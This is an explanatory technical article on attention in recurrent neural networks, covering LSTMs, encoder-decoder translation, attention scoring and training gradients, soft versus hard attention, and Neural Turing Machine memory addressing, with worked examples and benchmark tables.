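# Attention in recurrent neural networks, and whether attention weights explain what a model does

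## Recurrent networks and the limit of a single summary vector

Attention extends recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. It lets the network take a weighted average over many items at once, such as all the words of a sentence it is translating. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to display beside the words, with the large ones shaded. Researchers published such pictures from the start, and many readers took them as explanations of what a model had done. From 2019, other researchers tested whether the pictures were reliable explanations, and their results started a dispute over what the weights show.

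Attention became popular as a way to fix a weakness in the translation models of 2014. The weakness comes from how a recurrent network stores its input.

### How a recurrent network works

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Neural networks compute with vectors, so a model that handles text first swaps each word for one, typically several hundred numbers long. A recurrent network also carries a vector of its own from step to step, the hidden state. At step $t$ it combines the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with the vector $x_t$ of the current word:

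$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the simplest version, $f$ multiplies each of the two vectors by its own table of weights, adds the results and squashes every number in the sum into a fixed range. The tables stay the same at every step, so one network can handle sentences of any length. Given "the man left", the network computes $h_1$ from "the" and a starting vector, $h_2$ from $h_1$ and "man", and $h_3$ from $h_2$ and "left". All three words affect $h_3$, but "the" affects it only through $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden state has the same number of entries after these three words as it would after fifty.

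The weights in those tables usually start out random. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures the output's error as a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes with each weight. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next examples. One of the translation models described below went through 846,322 such updates in about 110 hours. The procedure works only if small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output. Choosing a single word out of fifty breaks that condition, because a slight change in a weight either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to another word.

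### Fading gradients and the LSTM

To get gradients for a recurrent network, the training program unrolls it, treating fifty steps as a network fifty layers deep whose layers share their weights. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out what this does to distant words. The effect of the hidden state at step $k$ on the hidden state at a later step $t$ is a product with one factor for each step in between:

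$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

The factors are matrices, but their product can shrink or grow much as a product of ordinary numbers does. If every factor has size 0.9, the contribution of a word five steps back is scaled by 0.59, and that of a word fifty steps back by 0.005. If every factor is 1.1, the fifty-step product is about 117. Researchers call these two failures vanishing and exploding gradients. Pascanu and colleagues proposed a simple fix for exploding gradients, which is to scale the gradient down whenever its length passes a threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix. The signal needed to learn a connection between two distant words has almost disappeared by the time it arrives, so training fits the weights to nearby words.

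The usual squashing function, the logistic sigmoid, makes this problem worse. It maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 0.25. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) showed in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the error signal therefore tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4.0 in absolute value. Larger weights do not prevent this, because they push the sigmoid into its flat regions, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

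Their remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its central part is a memory cell that keeps its content by adding to it. The cell's connection to itself has a weight of exactly 1.0, so the factor from one step to the next is 1, and a product of fifty ones is still 1. Around the cell sit gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them. The input gate controls how much new material enters the cell, and the output gate controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate in 2000, which controls how much of the old content survives. In the version now standard, the new content of the cell is

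new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate content.

In *Understanding LSTM Networks*, Olah (2015) describes a model that predicts the next word of a text. Its cell state might store the gender of the current subject so that the model can choose the right pronoun, and the forget gate would clear that entry when a new subject appears. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks. But gates don't change the size of the hidden state, so an LSTM with 1,000 cells has the same 1,000 cells for a long sentence as for a short one.

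A network that reads from left to right has another limitation, in that its hidden state at a given word reflects only the words up to that point. The bidirectional encoder gets around this with two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the sentence and the other backwards. At every position $j$ it joins their two hidden states end to end:

$$h_j = [\overrightarrow{h}_j ; \overleftarrow{h}_j]$$

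When both networks are LSTMs, the result is a BiLSTM. In "the man left", the joined state at "man" reflects "left" as well as "the". Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used a bidirectional encoder with 1,000 units in each direction, so the joined state for each word had 2,000 numbers. They expected each joined state to centre on the words near its position, because recurrent networks represent recent input best. Even so, the state at "man" summarises the whole sentence from that position, and attention weights apply to these states rather than to the words themselves.

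### One vector for a whole sentence

In 2014 several groups built translation models out of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and produces no output. Its last hidden state is the summary vector, and the decoder has to write the entire translation from it. At each step the decoder combines the summary vector $v$ with the words it has produced so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word, so that the probability of a whole translation is

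$$p(y_1, \dots, y_{T'} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes training the encoder and decoder together, by propagating the error from the decoder's outputs back through both.

The probabilities come from the softmax function. The decoder first computes a score $z_i$ for every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

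$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest score gets the largest share, no share is exactly zero, and a small change in any score changes all the shares slightly, so the network can be trained with gradients. Attention also uses softmax to turn scores into weights.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used LSTMs with four layers of 1,000 cells, which represented a sentence as 8,000 numbers. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, studied where such models fail. They used a smaller encoder, with 1,000 units of a simplified relative of the LSTM, and trained on English–French sentence pairs of at most 30 words, with a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language. They compared the model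 with Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase, using BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test sentences | Encoder–decoder | Moses |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 13.92 | 33.30 |
| 10–20 words | 20.99 | 32.00 |
| All lengths, no unknown words | 23.45 | 35.63 |
| 10–20 words, no unknown words | 27.03 | 35.40 |

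The encoder–decoder's score fell by a third when the test included sentences of every length instead of only those with 10 to 20 words. Moses's score did not fall, so the longer test sentences were not simply harder to score well on. In one of the encoder–decoder's sample translations, an English sentence about keeping licensed marijuana businesses away from schools and playgrounds became a French sentence about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

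Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long and complicated sentence. Their results also fit other explanations. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a word outside the vocabulary, and when sentences with such words are excluded, the gap between the two length groups shrinks from 7.1 points to 3.6. However, sentences without rare words are probably shorter on average, so the two causes are hard to separate. They also tried a very different encoder, which merges neighbouring words step by step into a single vector. It too did worse on long sentences, which led them to suspect the decoder. The models had also not seen long sentences in training, although a similar trend appeared when the limit was raised to 50 words. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) adds that few training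 corpora contain enough long sentences, and reports that cutting the input into short clauses before translating improved the translation of long sentences.

The best evidence that the vector's limited capacity is not the whole explanation comes from Sutskever and colleagues, whose model also had a single summary vector but, they reported, had no difficulty with long sentences. Feeding in the source sentence backwards, while leaving the translation in its normal order, raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal doesn't enlarge the vector or change the average distance between a source word and its translation, but it puts the first few source words close to the first few words of the translation, which gives training some short connections to start from. Part of the difficulty with long sentences therefore came from training over long distances, the same problem that vanishing gradients cause.

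However, reversal relies on the two languages having similar word order, at least at the beginning of the sentence, as *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out. WildML's *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* notes that reversal could make translation from Japanese to English worse, since the last word of a Japanese sentence may be the best guide to the first word of the English one.

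Bahdanau and colleagues instead removed the requirement that everything pass through one vector. Their decoder takes a new weighted average of all the encoder's hidden states for each word it writes. They trained models with and without this mechanism on the same data by the same procedure. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 BLEU and the attention model 26.75. The plain model's score fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention model's showed no decline even at 50 words or more. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain model trained on the longer ones. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of attention, because the attention model also had a bidirectional encoder and the plain model did not.

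Two years later, stronger models still showed the gap. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports that a deeper encoder–decoder beat an older four-layer one at nearly all lengths but still did worse on long sentences, while its attention counterpart maintained its performance beyond 70 words. A single summary vector probably hurts performance by limiting how much of the sentence the model can keep and by forcing the training signal through every intervening step. Attention eases both problems because it gives the decoder a short path to the hidden state at every source word.

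### Four extensions that share one mechanism

Translation was only one place where researchers were adding parts to recurrent networks. Olah and Carter (2016), in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought four such additions together in an essay of 8 September 2016 for Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanations of machine learning. Both worked at Google Brain, a research group at Google. The four were:

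- Neural Turing Machines give the network an external memory, an array of vectors that it reads from and writes to at every step.
- Attentional interfaces let the network draw on different parts of its input, or of another network's hidden states, at every step.
- Adaptive Computation Time lets the network spend more computation on some items of a sequence than on others.
- Neural Programmers let the network call ready-made operations, such as addition, and string them together into a program.

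Olah and Carter's main claim is that all four designs rely on attention. Each involves choosing which memory slot to read, which word to use, when to stop computing, or which operation to run. Choosing a single option outright gives no useful gradient for training, so the designers had the network use every option at once, in proportion to a weight, and blend the results. Olah and Carter illustrated this soft selection with interactive diagrams and presented it as easier than reinforcement learning, which commits to one option and tries to learn from the outcome. They ran no experiments of their own, and their case rests on how the four designs work. In the translation model, the options are the encoder's hidden states, and the decoder receives their weighted average.

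## How one recurrent network attends to the states of another

In the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the weights in the decoder's average depend on the decoder's hidden state, so they change as the translation proceeds.

### Score, softmax, average

Call the encoder's hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The decoder scores them against a vector called the query, $q$, which in this model is the decoder's hidden state just before it writes the next word. Attention then takes three steps:

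1. Score every hidden state against the query: $e_j = \text{score}(h_j, q)$.
2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax: $\alpha_j = \exp(e_j) / \sum_k \exp(e_k)$.
3. Take the weighted average of the hidden states: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$.

The result, $c$, is the context vector. Suppose a sentence of three words has the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The context vector is then

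$$c = 0.665\,(1,0) + 0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(1,1) = (0.755,\ 0.335)$$

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, and a state that scores 1 higher than another always gets 2.718 times as much weight. The context vector has as many entries as a single hidden state, however long the sentence is.

The decoder computes its new hidden state from the context vector, its previous hidden state and the last word it generated. The new state supplies the query for the next step, so the attention weights at one step can affect the weights at every later step. The older encoder–decoder is a special case of this design in which the context vector is always a single summary vector, the last state of the forward encoder, whatever the query.

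### Additive and dot-product scores

The three steps leave open how to compute the score. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network with one layer of 1,000 units:

$$e_j = v \cdot \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 q)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned tables of weights, $v$ is a learned vector (unrelated to the summary vector of the older models), and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. This is called the additive score because it multiplies each of the two vectors by its table and adds the results. The network has to be small because the decoder runs it once for every pair of a source word and an output word, or 2,500 times for a 50-word sentence with a 50-word translation. The term $W_1 h_j$ doesn't involve the query, so the program can compute it once per source word and reuse it.

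The dot-product score is simpler. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results:

$$e_j = q \cdot h_j$$

The dot product has no learned weights, so the encoder and decoder must learn to produce states that point in similar directions when they belong together. The two vectors must also have the same number of entries. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried the dot product alongside a "general" version, $q \cdot W h_j$, whose learned matrix $W$ allows vectors of different sizes. Their query was the decoder's current hidden state, computed after it had read the previous output word, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues used the state before that. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, passed both vectors through small networks and took the dot product of the outputs.

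The additive score can express some patterns that the dot product can't. In the example above, the third hidden state is the sum of the other two. A query's dot product with a sum of states is the sum of its dot products with each state, so if the first two states score 2 and 1, the third must score 3 and can't score 0. The general version has the same limitation. The additive score can give 2, 1 and 0 because tanh makes the score a nonlinear function of the state. This probably matters little in translation, where the states have a thousand entries or more and are unlikely to be exact sums of one another.

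Luong and colleagues compared the options on English–German translation. The dot product reached 18.6 BLEU and the general version 17.3. A third scheme, location scoring, computes the weights from the query alone, yet it reached 18.1. When a program used the weights to replace unknown words in the output, the dot product's lead over location scoring widened, with scores of 20.5 and 19.3. This step relies on the largest weight falling on the right source word. The additive version predicted the reference translations less well than the others, but Luong and colleagues had simplified it by fixing the part of the table that applies to the source states. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the version that Bahdanau and colleagues used.

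### How training moves the scores

The training data contain pairs of sentences but no labels for which source word produced which output word. The network has to learn where to attend using only the gradient of the loss on its output.

Let $L$ be the loss and $g$ its gradient at the context vector, so that moving $c$ in the direction of $g$ raises the loss and moving it the opposite way lowers it. A small increase in the weight $\alpha_j$ shifts $c$ along $h_j$, so the loss changes at the rate $h_j \cdot g$. The weights themselves depend on the scores. Raising score $i$ raises its own weight and lowers all the others, and for the softmax the exact rates are

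$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_j(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two rates and adding over all positions gives the gradient at score $i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \sum_j (h_j \cdot g)\,\alpha_j(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_i) = \alpha_i\,(h_i \cdot g) - \alpha_i\,(c \cdot g) = \alpha_i\,(h_i - c)\cdot g$$

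The context vector is the current weighted average of the hidden states. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises when shifting the context vector towards its hidden state would lower the loss, and falls when that shift would raise the loss.

If $g = (0, -1)$ in the earlier example, increasing the second entry of the context vector would lower the loss. The gradients at the three scores are then 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060, so training lowers the first score, whose state has a 0 in the second entry, and raises the other two. The three gradients always add up to zero.

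The second and third states would help equally, since both have a 1 in the second entry. But the second gets 2.7 times the push of the third, because its weight is 2.7 times as large. A state with a weight of 0.001 gets hardly any push even if it holds what the decoder needs, so states that have larger weights early on tend to keep them.

Two papers derive the same formula for newer models. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) calls the comparison with the average an "advantage", a reinforcement learning term for how much better one action is than the average of the possible actions. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) presents it as a theorem, in which the attention weights correspond to the system's policy for choosing actions. A reinforcement learner usually has to estimate the advantage by trying actions, whereas soft attention allows the gradient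 for every state to be computed in one calculation.

The gradient at each score passes to the states and to $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$, which all sentences share, so training cannot set each score independently. Gradients also reach the encoder through the average $c$, since a change in $h_j$ changes $c$ in proportion to $\alpha_j$. Chan and colleagues compare this route to a skip connection, a link that lets gradients bypass the steps in between.

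### What the network learns first

Bahdanau and colleagues set every entry of $v$ to zero before training, so at first all scores were zero, all weights were equal, and the context vector was a plain average of the source states. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argued that a model moves from nearly uniform weights to weights that favour particular words in two stages. While the weights are still nearly uniform, the model first learns which input words go with which output words, because they often occur in the same sentence pairs. It then learns which input words to attend to. Once it has linked the German "Film" to "movie", for example, putting more weight on "Film" when "movie" is the correct output lowers the loss, so training increases that weight.

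They measured the first kind of knowledge by replacing the context vector with a single hidden state and recording the probability that the model then gave to the correct output. A high probability means that the state at that position is enough to predict the output. They computed this probe for models whose attention weights were frozen at uniform throughout training, so the models could learn about words but not about where to attend. They then trained ordinary attention models and checked how often the position with the largest attention weight was in the top 5% of positions ranked by the frozen model's probe. This happened 53% of the time for film reviews, against 5% by chance, and 36% of the time for German–English translation, against 7% by chance.

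To judge how close the probe's agreement was, Snell and colleagues trained each ordinary model again from a different random start and recorded its accuracy when its weights first agreed with the original's more closely than the probe's did. On film reviews, the second model had reached 87% accuracy by then, close to its final 90%. In German–English translation, it was predicting only 36% of words correctly, against 67% at the end. Knowledge of individual words therefore accounts for most of what the weights do in the review classifier, but only for an early part of what they do in translation.

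In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues took away the word knowledge by training a model to copy inputs that were all reorderings of the same 40 words. Since every input contained every word, co-occurrence gave no clue about which word went with which. In some of the 20 runs, the model failed to learn the task at all. When each input used 40 words drawn from a list of 60, it succeeded every time. This is better evidence than the agreement figures because the experiment changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. Some runs still succeeded on the harder version, which suggests that co-occurrence helps attention form but isn't strictly necessary.

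If the two-stage account is right, it explains why attention weights often fall on words that matter to a text classifier even though nothing in the training objective rewards this. But Snell and colleagues also showed that its assumptions can fail. One assumption is that each hidden state mainly holds information about its own word. In a toy task where the label depended on whether one keyword appeared among 40 words, this was true early in training. After long training under uniform weights, the state at the last position gave the strongest evidence, because the LSTM had carried the information along. The account also assumes that the model can put its weights wherever they would help. When the task was to apply one fixed reordering to the input, the model always failed, although its word knowledge was the same as in the copying task. Snell and colleagues attributed this to a tendency of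 LSTMs to attend from left to right.

Snell and colleagues also constructed a case in which the best weights give nothing to the most informative state. There are three possible output words, and the first is correct. The first state gives all three words equal scores, so the correct word has a probability of one third. The second state gives them scores of 0, −10 and 5, and the third gives 0, 5 and −10. Either of these alone makes the correct word less than 1% likely, because it scores a wrong word much higher. But averaging the two gives scores of 0, −2.5 and −2.5, which raises the probability of the correct word to 86%. The loss is lowest when the second and third states each get half the weight and the first gets none. Snell and colleagues think such cases are rare in real data.

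*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) argues that a similar order of events can occur in Transformers, which replace recurrence entirely with attention, and that attention can learn later than the output layer. In one of its proofs, the first phase of training separates the output weight of a target symbol from those of the background symbols, and the attention weights change only in the second phase.

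### Translation with and without attention

The table gives the full set of English–French BLEU scores for the plain and attention models of Bahdanau and colleagues, with Moses for comparison.

| Model | Longest training sentence | All test sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder–decoder | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Plain encoder–decoder | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
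| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added between 7 and 9 points in every comparison. The advantage didn't come from extra training, since the 50-word attention model made 288,000 updates in about 110 hours, fewer than half of the plain model's 600,000. With more than twice the training time, the attention model scored higher than Moses on sentences without unknown words, although Moses had also learned from another 418 million words of French text. On the full test set, the attention model still scored almost 5 points lower, probably because it couldn't translate words outside its 30,000-word vocabulary.

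The plain model translated long sentences less well than short ones, while the attention model did not have this problem. Individual translations show the difference. One long test sentence describes a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain model translated the first part correctly but then wrote that the right depended on the doctor's state of health. The attention model preserved the meaning of the whole sentence.

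Luong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding attention to a four-layer LSTM translator that reads in one direction only, so the gain could not come from a bidirectional encoder. English–German BLEU rose from 14.0 to 16.8, and their attention models also held their quality as sentences grew longer. The 2.8-point gain came from location scoring, so the decoder benefited from a direct path to the source states even when the weights did not depend directly on what those states contained. Feeding the result of each attention step into the next, so that the decoder could track what it had already covered, raised the score to 18.1.

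### Speech and images

The encoder can also take inputs other than words, such as speech. Chan and colleagues trained a model to transcribe speech one character at a time, using about three million Google voice searches, or roughly 2,000 hours of audio. A recording can contain thousands of short slices of sound, far more than the words in a sentence, so successive layers of their encoder merged neighbouring states, leaving one-eighth as many to score. Without this merging, error rates were still much higher after a month of training.

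The model got 14.1% of words wrong, and 10.3% when a separate language model helped choose among its candidate transcripts. Google's best conventional system got 8.0% wrong. Without attention, the model memorised the training transcripts and did not use the sound, even though the training set was large. After training, the attention model's weights were usually concentrated on a few slices.

Xu, Ba and colleagues applied attention to image captioning in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015). *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025) calls their model the first to do so. An image-recognition network divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and produces a vector for each of the 196 cells. An LSTM then writes the caption. Before each word, it scores the 196 vectors with a small network, using its previous hidden state as the query. The three steps are the same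 as in translation, with cells in place of source words.

### Soft and hard attention

All the models so far use soft attention, which blends all the vectors in proportion to their weights. Xu and colleagues also built a version with hard attention, which computes the same weights but uses them as the probabilities for drawing one cell at random, and passes only that cell's vector to the decoder. If the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, hard attention returns the first vector about two times in three, whereas soft attention returns the same blend every time.

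Hard attention needs another training method, because drawing a cell is a jump with no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The program draws a cell $s$, checks how probable the model then makes the correct caption $y$, and compares the result with a running average $b$ of earlier results. It changes score $i$ in proportion to

$$(\log p(y \mid s) - b)\,(\delta_{is} - \alpha_i)$$

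If the caption was more probable than usual, the score of the drawn cell goes up and the others go down, and the reverse happens if it was less probable. This again rewards a choice for doing better than average, but each update tests only one choice, so the estimate is noisy. The running average reduces the noise. Xu and colleagues also added a term that keeps the weights spread out, and they trained the hard model with the soft blend instead of a draw on a randomly chosen half of the images.

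| Dataset | Soft, BLEU-4 | Hard, BLEU-4 | Soft, METEOR | Hard, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

BLEU-4 and METEOR both measure overlap with human captions, BLEU-4 by counting matching sequences of up to four words. Hard attention did better on BLEU-4 for all three sets of images, while soft attention did better on METEOR for two of them, though only slightly on Flickr30k. The main argument for soft attention is therefore that it is easier to train, because it uses ordinary gradients and needs no sampling.

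Bahdanau and colleagues also thought soft attention was better suited to translation. In translating "the man" into "l'homme", the noun determines whether "the" becomes "le", "la" or "l'", and soft attention can draw on both words at once. The argument is weaker for their own model, because its bidirectional encoder had already put information about "man" into the state at "the".

Xu and colleagues describe soft attention as an approximation to hard attention, in which the model makes one pass with the average vector instead of averaging its predictions over all possible draws. This approximation can be very inaccurate. In the three-word example from Snell and colleagues, a hard model with half its weight on each of the two misleading states would give the correct word a probability below 1% whichever state it drew, while the soft blend gives 86%. The weights under hard attention are the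 probabilities of using each state alone, whereas soft attention uses them to mix the states, and the mixture may lead to predictions unlike those from any single state.

Luong and colleagues tried a compromise they called local attention. Their decoder predicts a position in the source sentence and averages only the states within ten words of it, using a bell curve to reduce the weights of more distant states. Because the predicted position can be a fraction, the weights change smoothly with it, and ordinary gradients work almost everywhere. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) describes local attention as a way to make hard attention differentiable. The best local model scored 19.0 BLEU on English–German, against 18.6 for the best model that averaged over the whole sentence.

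Local attention also saves computation. Soft attention must process every option at every step, so its computation grows with the number of options, which Olah and Carter consider a major weakness. Selecting a few options in advance takes less computation but brings back part of the training problem. *SAS* (2026) derives the gradients for a model that divides its input into blocks and uses only the highest-scoring ones. An omitted block's score still changes, because the softmax links all the scores, but the change doesn't depend on the block's content. The model can't learn that the block would have helped unless every block takes part in training.

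## Attention over an external memory

A translation model's decoder can read the encoder's hidden states but can't change them. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a network that uses attention to both read and rewrite an external memory, a table in which each row, or slot, holds one vector. The network is named after Alan Turing's abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the paper's copying experiments, the memory had 128 slots of 20 numbers each.

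The network that operates the memory is called the controller. It was either an LSTM or a feedforward network, which has no hidden state of its own. The whole system is recurrent with either controller, because the memory's contents carry over from one step to the next. The design also lets the network store more without learning more weights. Doubling the number of units in an LSTM roughly quadruples its weights, whereas adding memory slots adds none.

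The controller uses soft selection: at each step it reads from every slot and writes to every slot, in proportion to attention weights.

### Content match, mixing, shift and sharpening

The controller computes these weights in four stages. It begins with a content match. The controller outputs a vector $k$, called the key, which serves as the query. It compares the key with each slot $M(i)$ by cosine similarity $K$, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

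$$w^c(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, K[k, M(j)])}$$

The controller also outputs the key strength, $\beta$. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so without this factor the weights would be almost equal. If one of 128 slots matches the key perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0, the matching slot gets a weight of 0.02 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.99 when $\beta$ is 10.

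Next, a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes the content weights with the weights from the previous step:

$$w^g = g\,w^c + (1-g)\,w_{t-1}$$

The third stage shifts the weights along the table. The controller outputs a set of shares $s$ for the allowed shifts, for example −1, 0 and +1, and each slot receives weight from its neighbours accordingly:

$$\tilde w(i) = \sum_j w^g(j)\, s(i-j)$$

Positions wrap around, so a shift of +1 moves the weight on the last slot to the first. If the shares aren't concentrated on a single shift, the weights blur. Graves and colleagues give the example of shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which spread a weight of 1 on a single slot over three slots. After twenty such shifts, the largest weight would be about 0.20. The last stage corrects this by raising every weight to a power $\gamma \geq 1$ and rescaling:

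$$w(i) = \frac{\tilde w(i)^\gamma}{\sum_j \tilde w(j)^\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the blurred weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015.

The table shows all the stages for a memory of four slots, with a gate of 0.5, a shift of +1 and an exponent of 2.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content weights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Previous weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
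| After mixing | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the shift | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After sharpening | 0.006 | 0.285 | 0.703 | 0.006 |

Slot 3 gets the largest weight because it comes after slot 2, which the previous step used, even though the key matched slot 1 best. A large weight in this model is therefore not a reliable sign that the slot's content matched the key.

Graves and colleagues included addressing by location because some tasks have to work whatever values are stored. For example, a program that multiplies $x$ by $y$ needs to find the two numbers without knowing what they are. Content matching could in principle do this too, if each slot stored its own address as part of its content, but in their experiments built-in shifts proved essential for some kinds of generalisation. The controller can also combine the two methods, finding the start of a block by content and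 then stepping to a particular entry inside it.

### Reading, erasing and adding

To read, the controller takes the weighted average of the slots, just as a decoder takes its context vector from the encoder's hidden states:

$$r = \sum_i w(i)\, M(i)$$

Writing has two parts, modelled on the LSTM's forget and input gates. The controller outputs an erase vector $e$, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a$. Each slot then changes in proportion to its write weight:

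$$M(i) \leftarrow M(i) \odot (1 - w(i)\,e) + w(i)\,a$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication of matching entries. Suppose slot 3 holds (0.4, 0.2) and has the weight 0.703 from the example. With the erase vector $e = (1, 0)$ and the add vector $a = (0.8, 0)$, the slot's first entry becomes $0.4 \times 0.297 + 0.703 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, and its second stays at 0.2. Separate erase and add vectors let the controller update part of a slot and leave the rest unchanged.

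Olah and Carter describe a simpler write, in which each slot becomes a blend of its old content and a new value. This is the case where every entry of the erase vector is 1:

$$M(i) \leftarrow (1 - w(i))\,M(i) + w(i)\,a$$

When the weights are spread out, a vector written to memory comes back smaller when it is read. Suppose the controller writes a vector $a$ into an empty memory with the final weights in the table, then reads with the same weights. Each slot holds $w(i)\,a$, so the read returns $\sum_i w(i)^2\, a$, which is 0.58 times the original vector. Reliable storage therefore depends on a weight close to 1 on a single slot.

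### Copying beyond the training lengths

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, and must then reproduce the sequence without further input. Graves and colleagues trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and compared a three-layer LSTM with Neural Turing Machines using each kind of controller. Both Neural Turing Machines learned much faster and reached a lower error than the LSTM.

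The difference was larger on sequences longer than any in training. The Neural Turing Machine copied test sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed everything after it back by one place. The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 almost perfectly but failed beyond that, and the part it got right became shorter as the sequence grew. Memory size limited the Neural Turing Machine, since after writing to 128 slots it wrapped around and overwrote the earlier contents.

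Graves and colleagues concluded from plots of the read and write weights that the model had learned a short program. It writes each vector to the next slot, returns to the first slot when the end marker arrives, and reads the slots in the same order. It finds the first slot again by matching content, and moves from one slot to the next by shifting the previous weights. This would explain the model's success on longer sequences, because moving by one slot works the same way at the fiftieth vector as at the fifth.

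The repeat-copy task adds a number specifying how many copies the network must produce before it emits an end marker. Training used sequences of 1 to 10 vectors and 1 to 10 repeats. The LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine both learned the task perfectly, though the LSTM took longer. Graves and colleagues then doubled the maximum sequence length and, in a separate test, the maximum number of repeats. The LSTM failed both tests. The Neural Turing Machine handled longer sequences almost perfectly. It also went on copying fairly accurately past ten repeats, but it failed to track the number of repeats and emitted an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues thought the likely cause was that the input represented the number of repeats as a single numerical value, which does not generalize well beyond the training range.

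In a third task, associative recall, the network sees a list of items, then one of them again, and must output the item that followed it. The Neural Turing Machine came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. Training lists had at most six items, but the version with a feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of twelve. The memory plots suggested that the model stored a compressed code for each item after seeing it, found the repeated item's code by content, and moved to the next slot.

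These tasks suit a table with slots in a fixed order, and the Neural Turing Machine's advantage over the LSTM was smaller on other tasks. When predicting random bits from patterns seen earlier in the sequence, it only slightly outperformed the LSTM and never matched the best possible predictor. Olah and Carter also point out that it could not learn to add or multiply numbers, and that conventional methods for generating programs could easily solve many of its tasks.

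### The Differentiable Neural Computer

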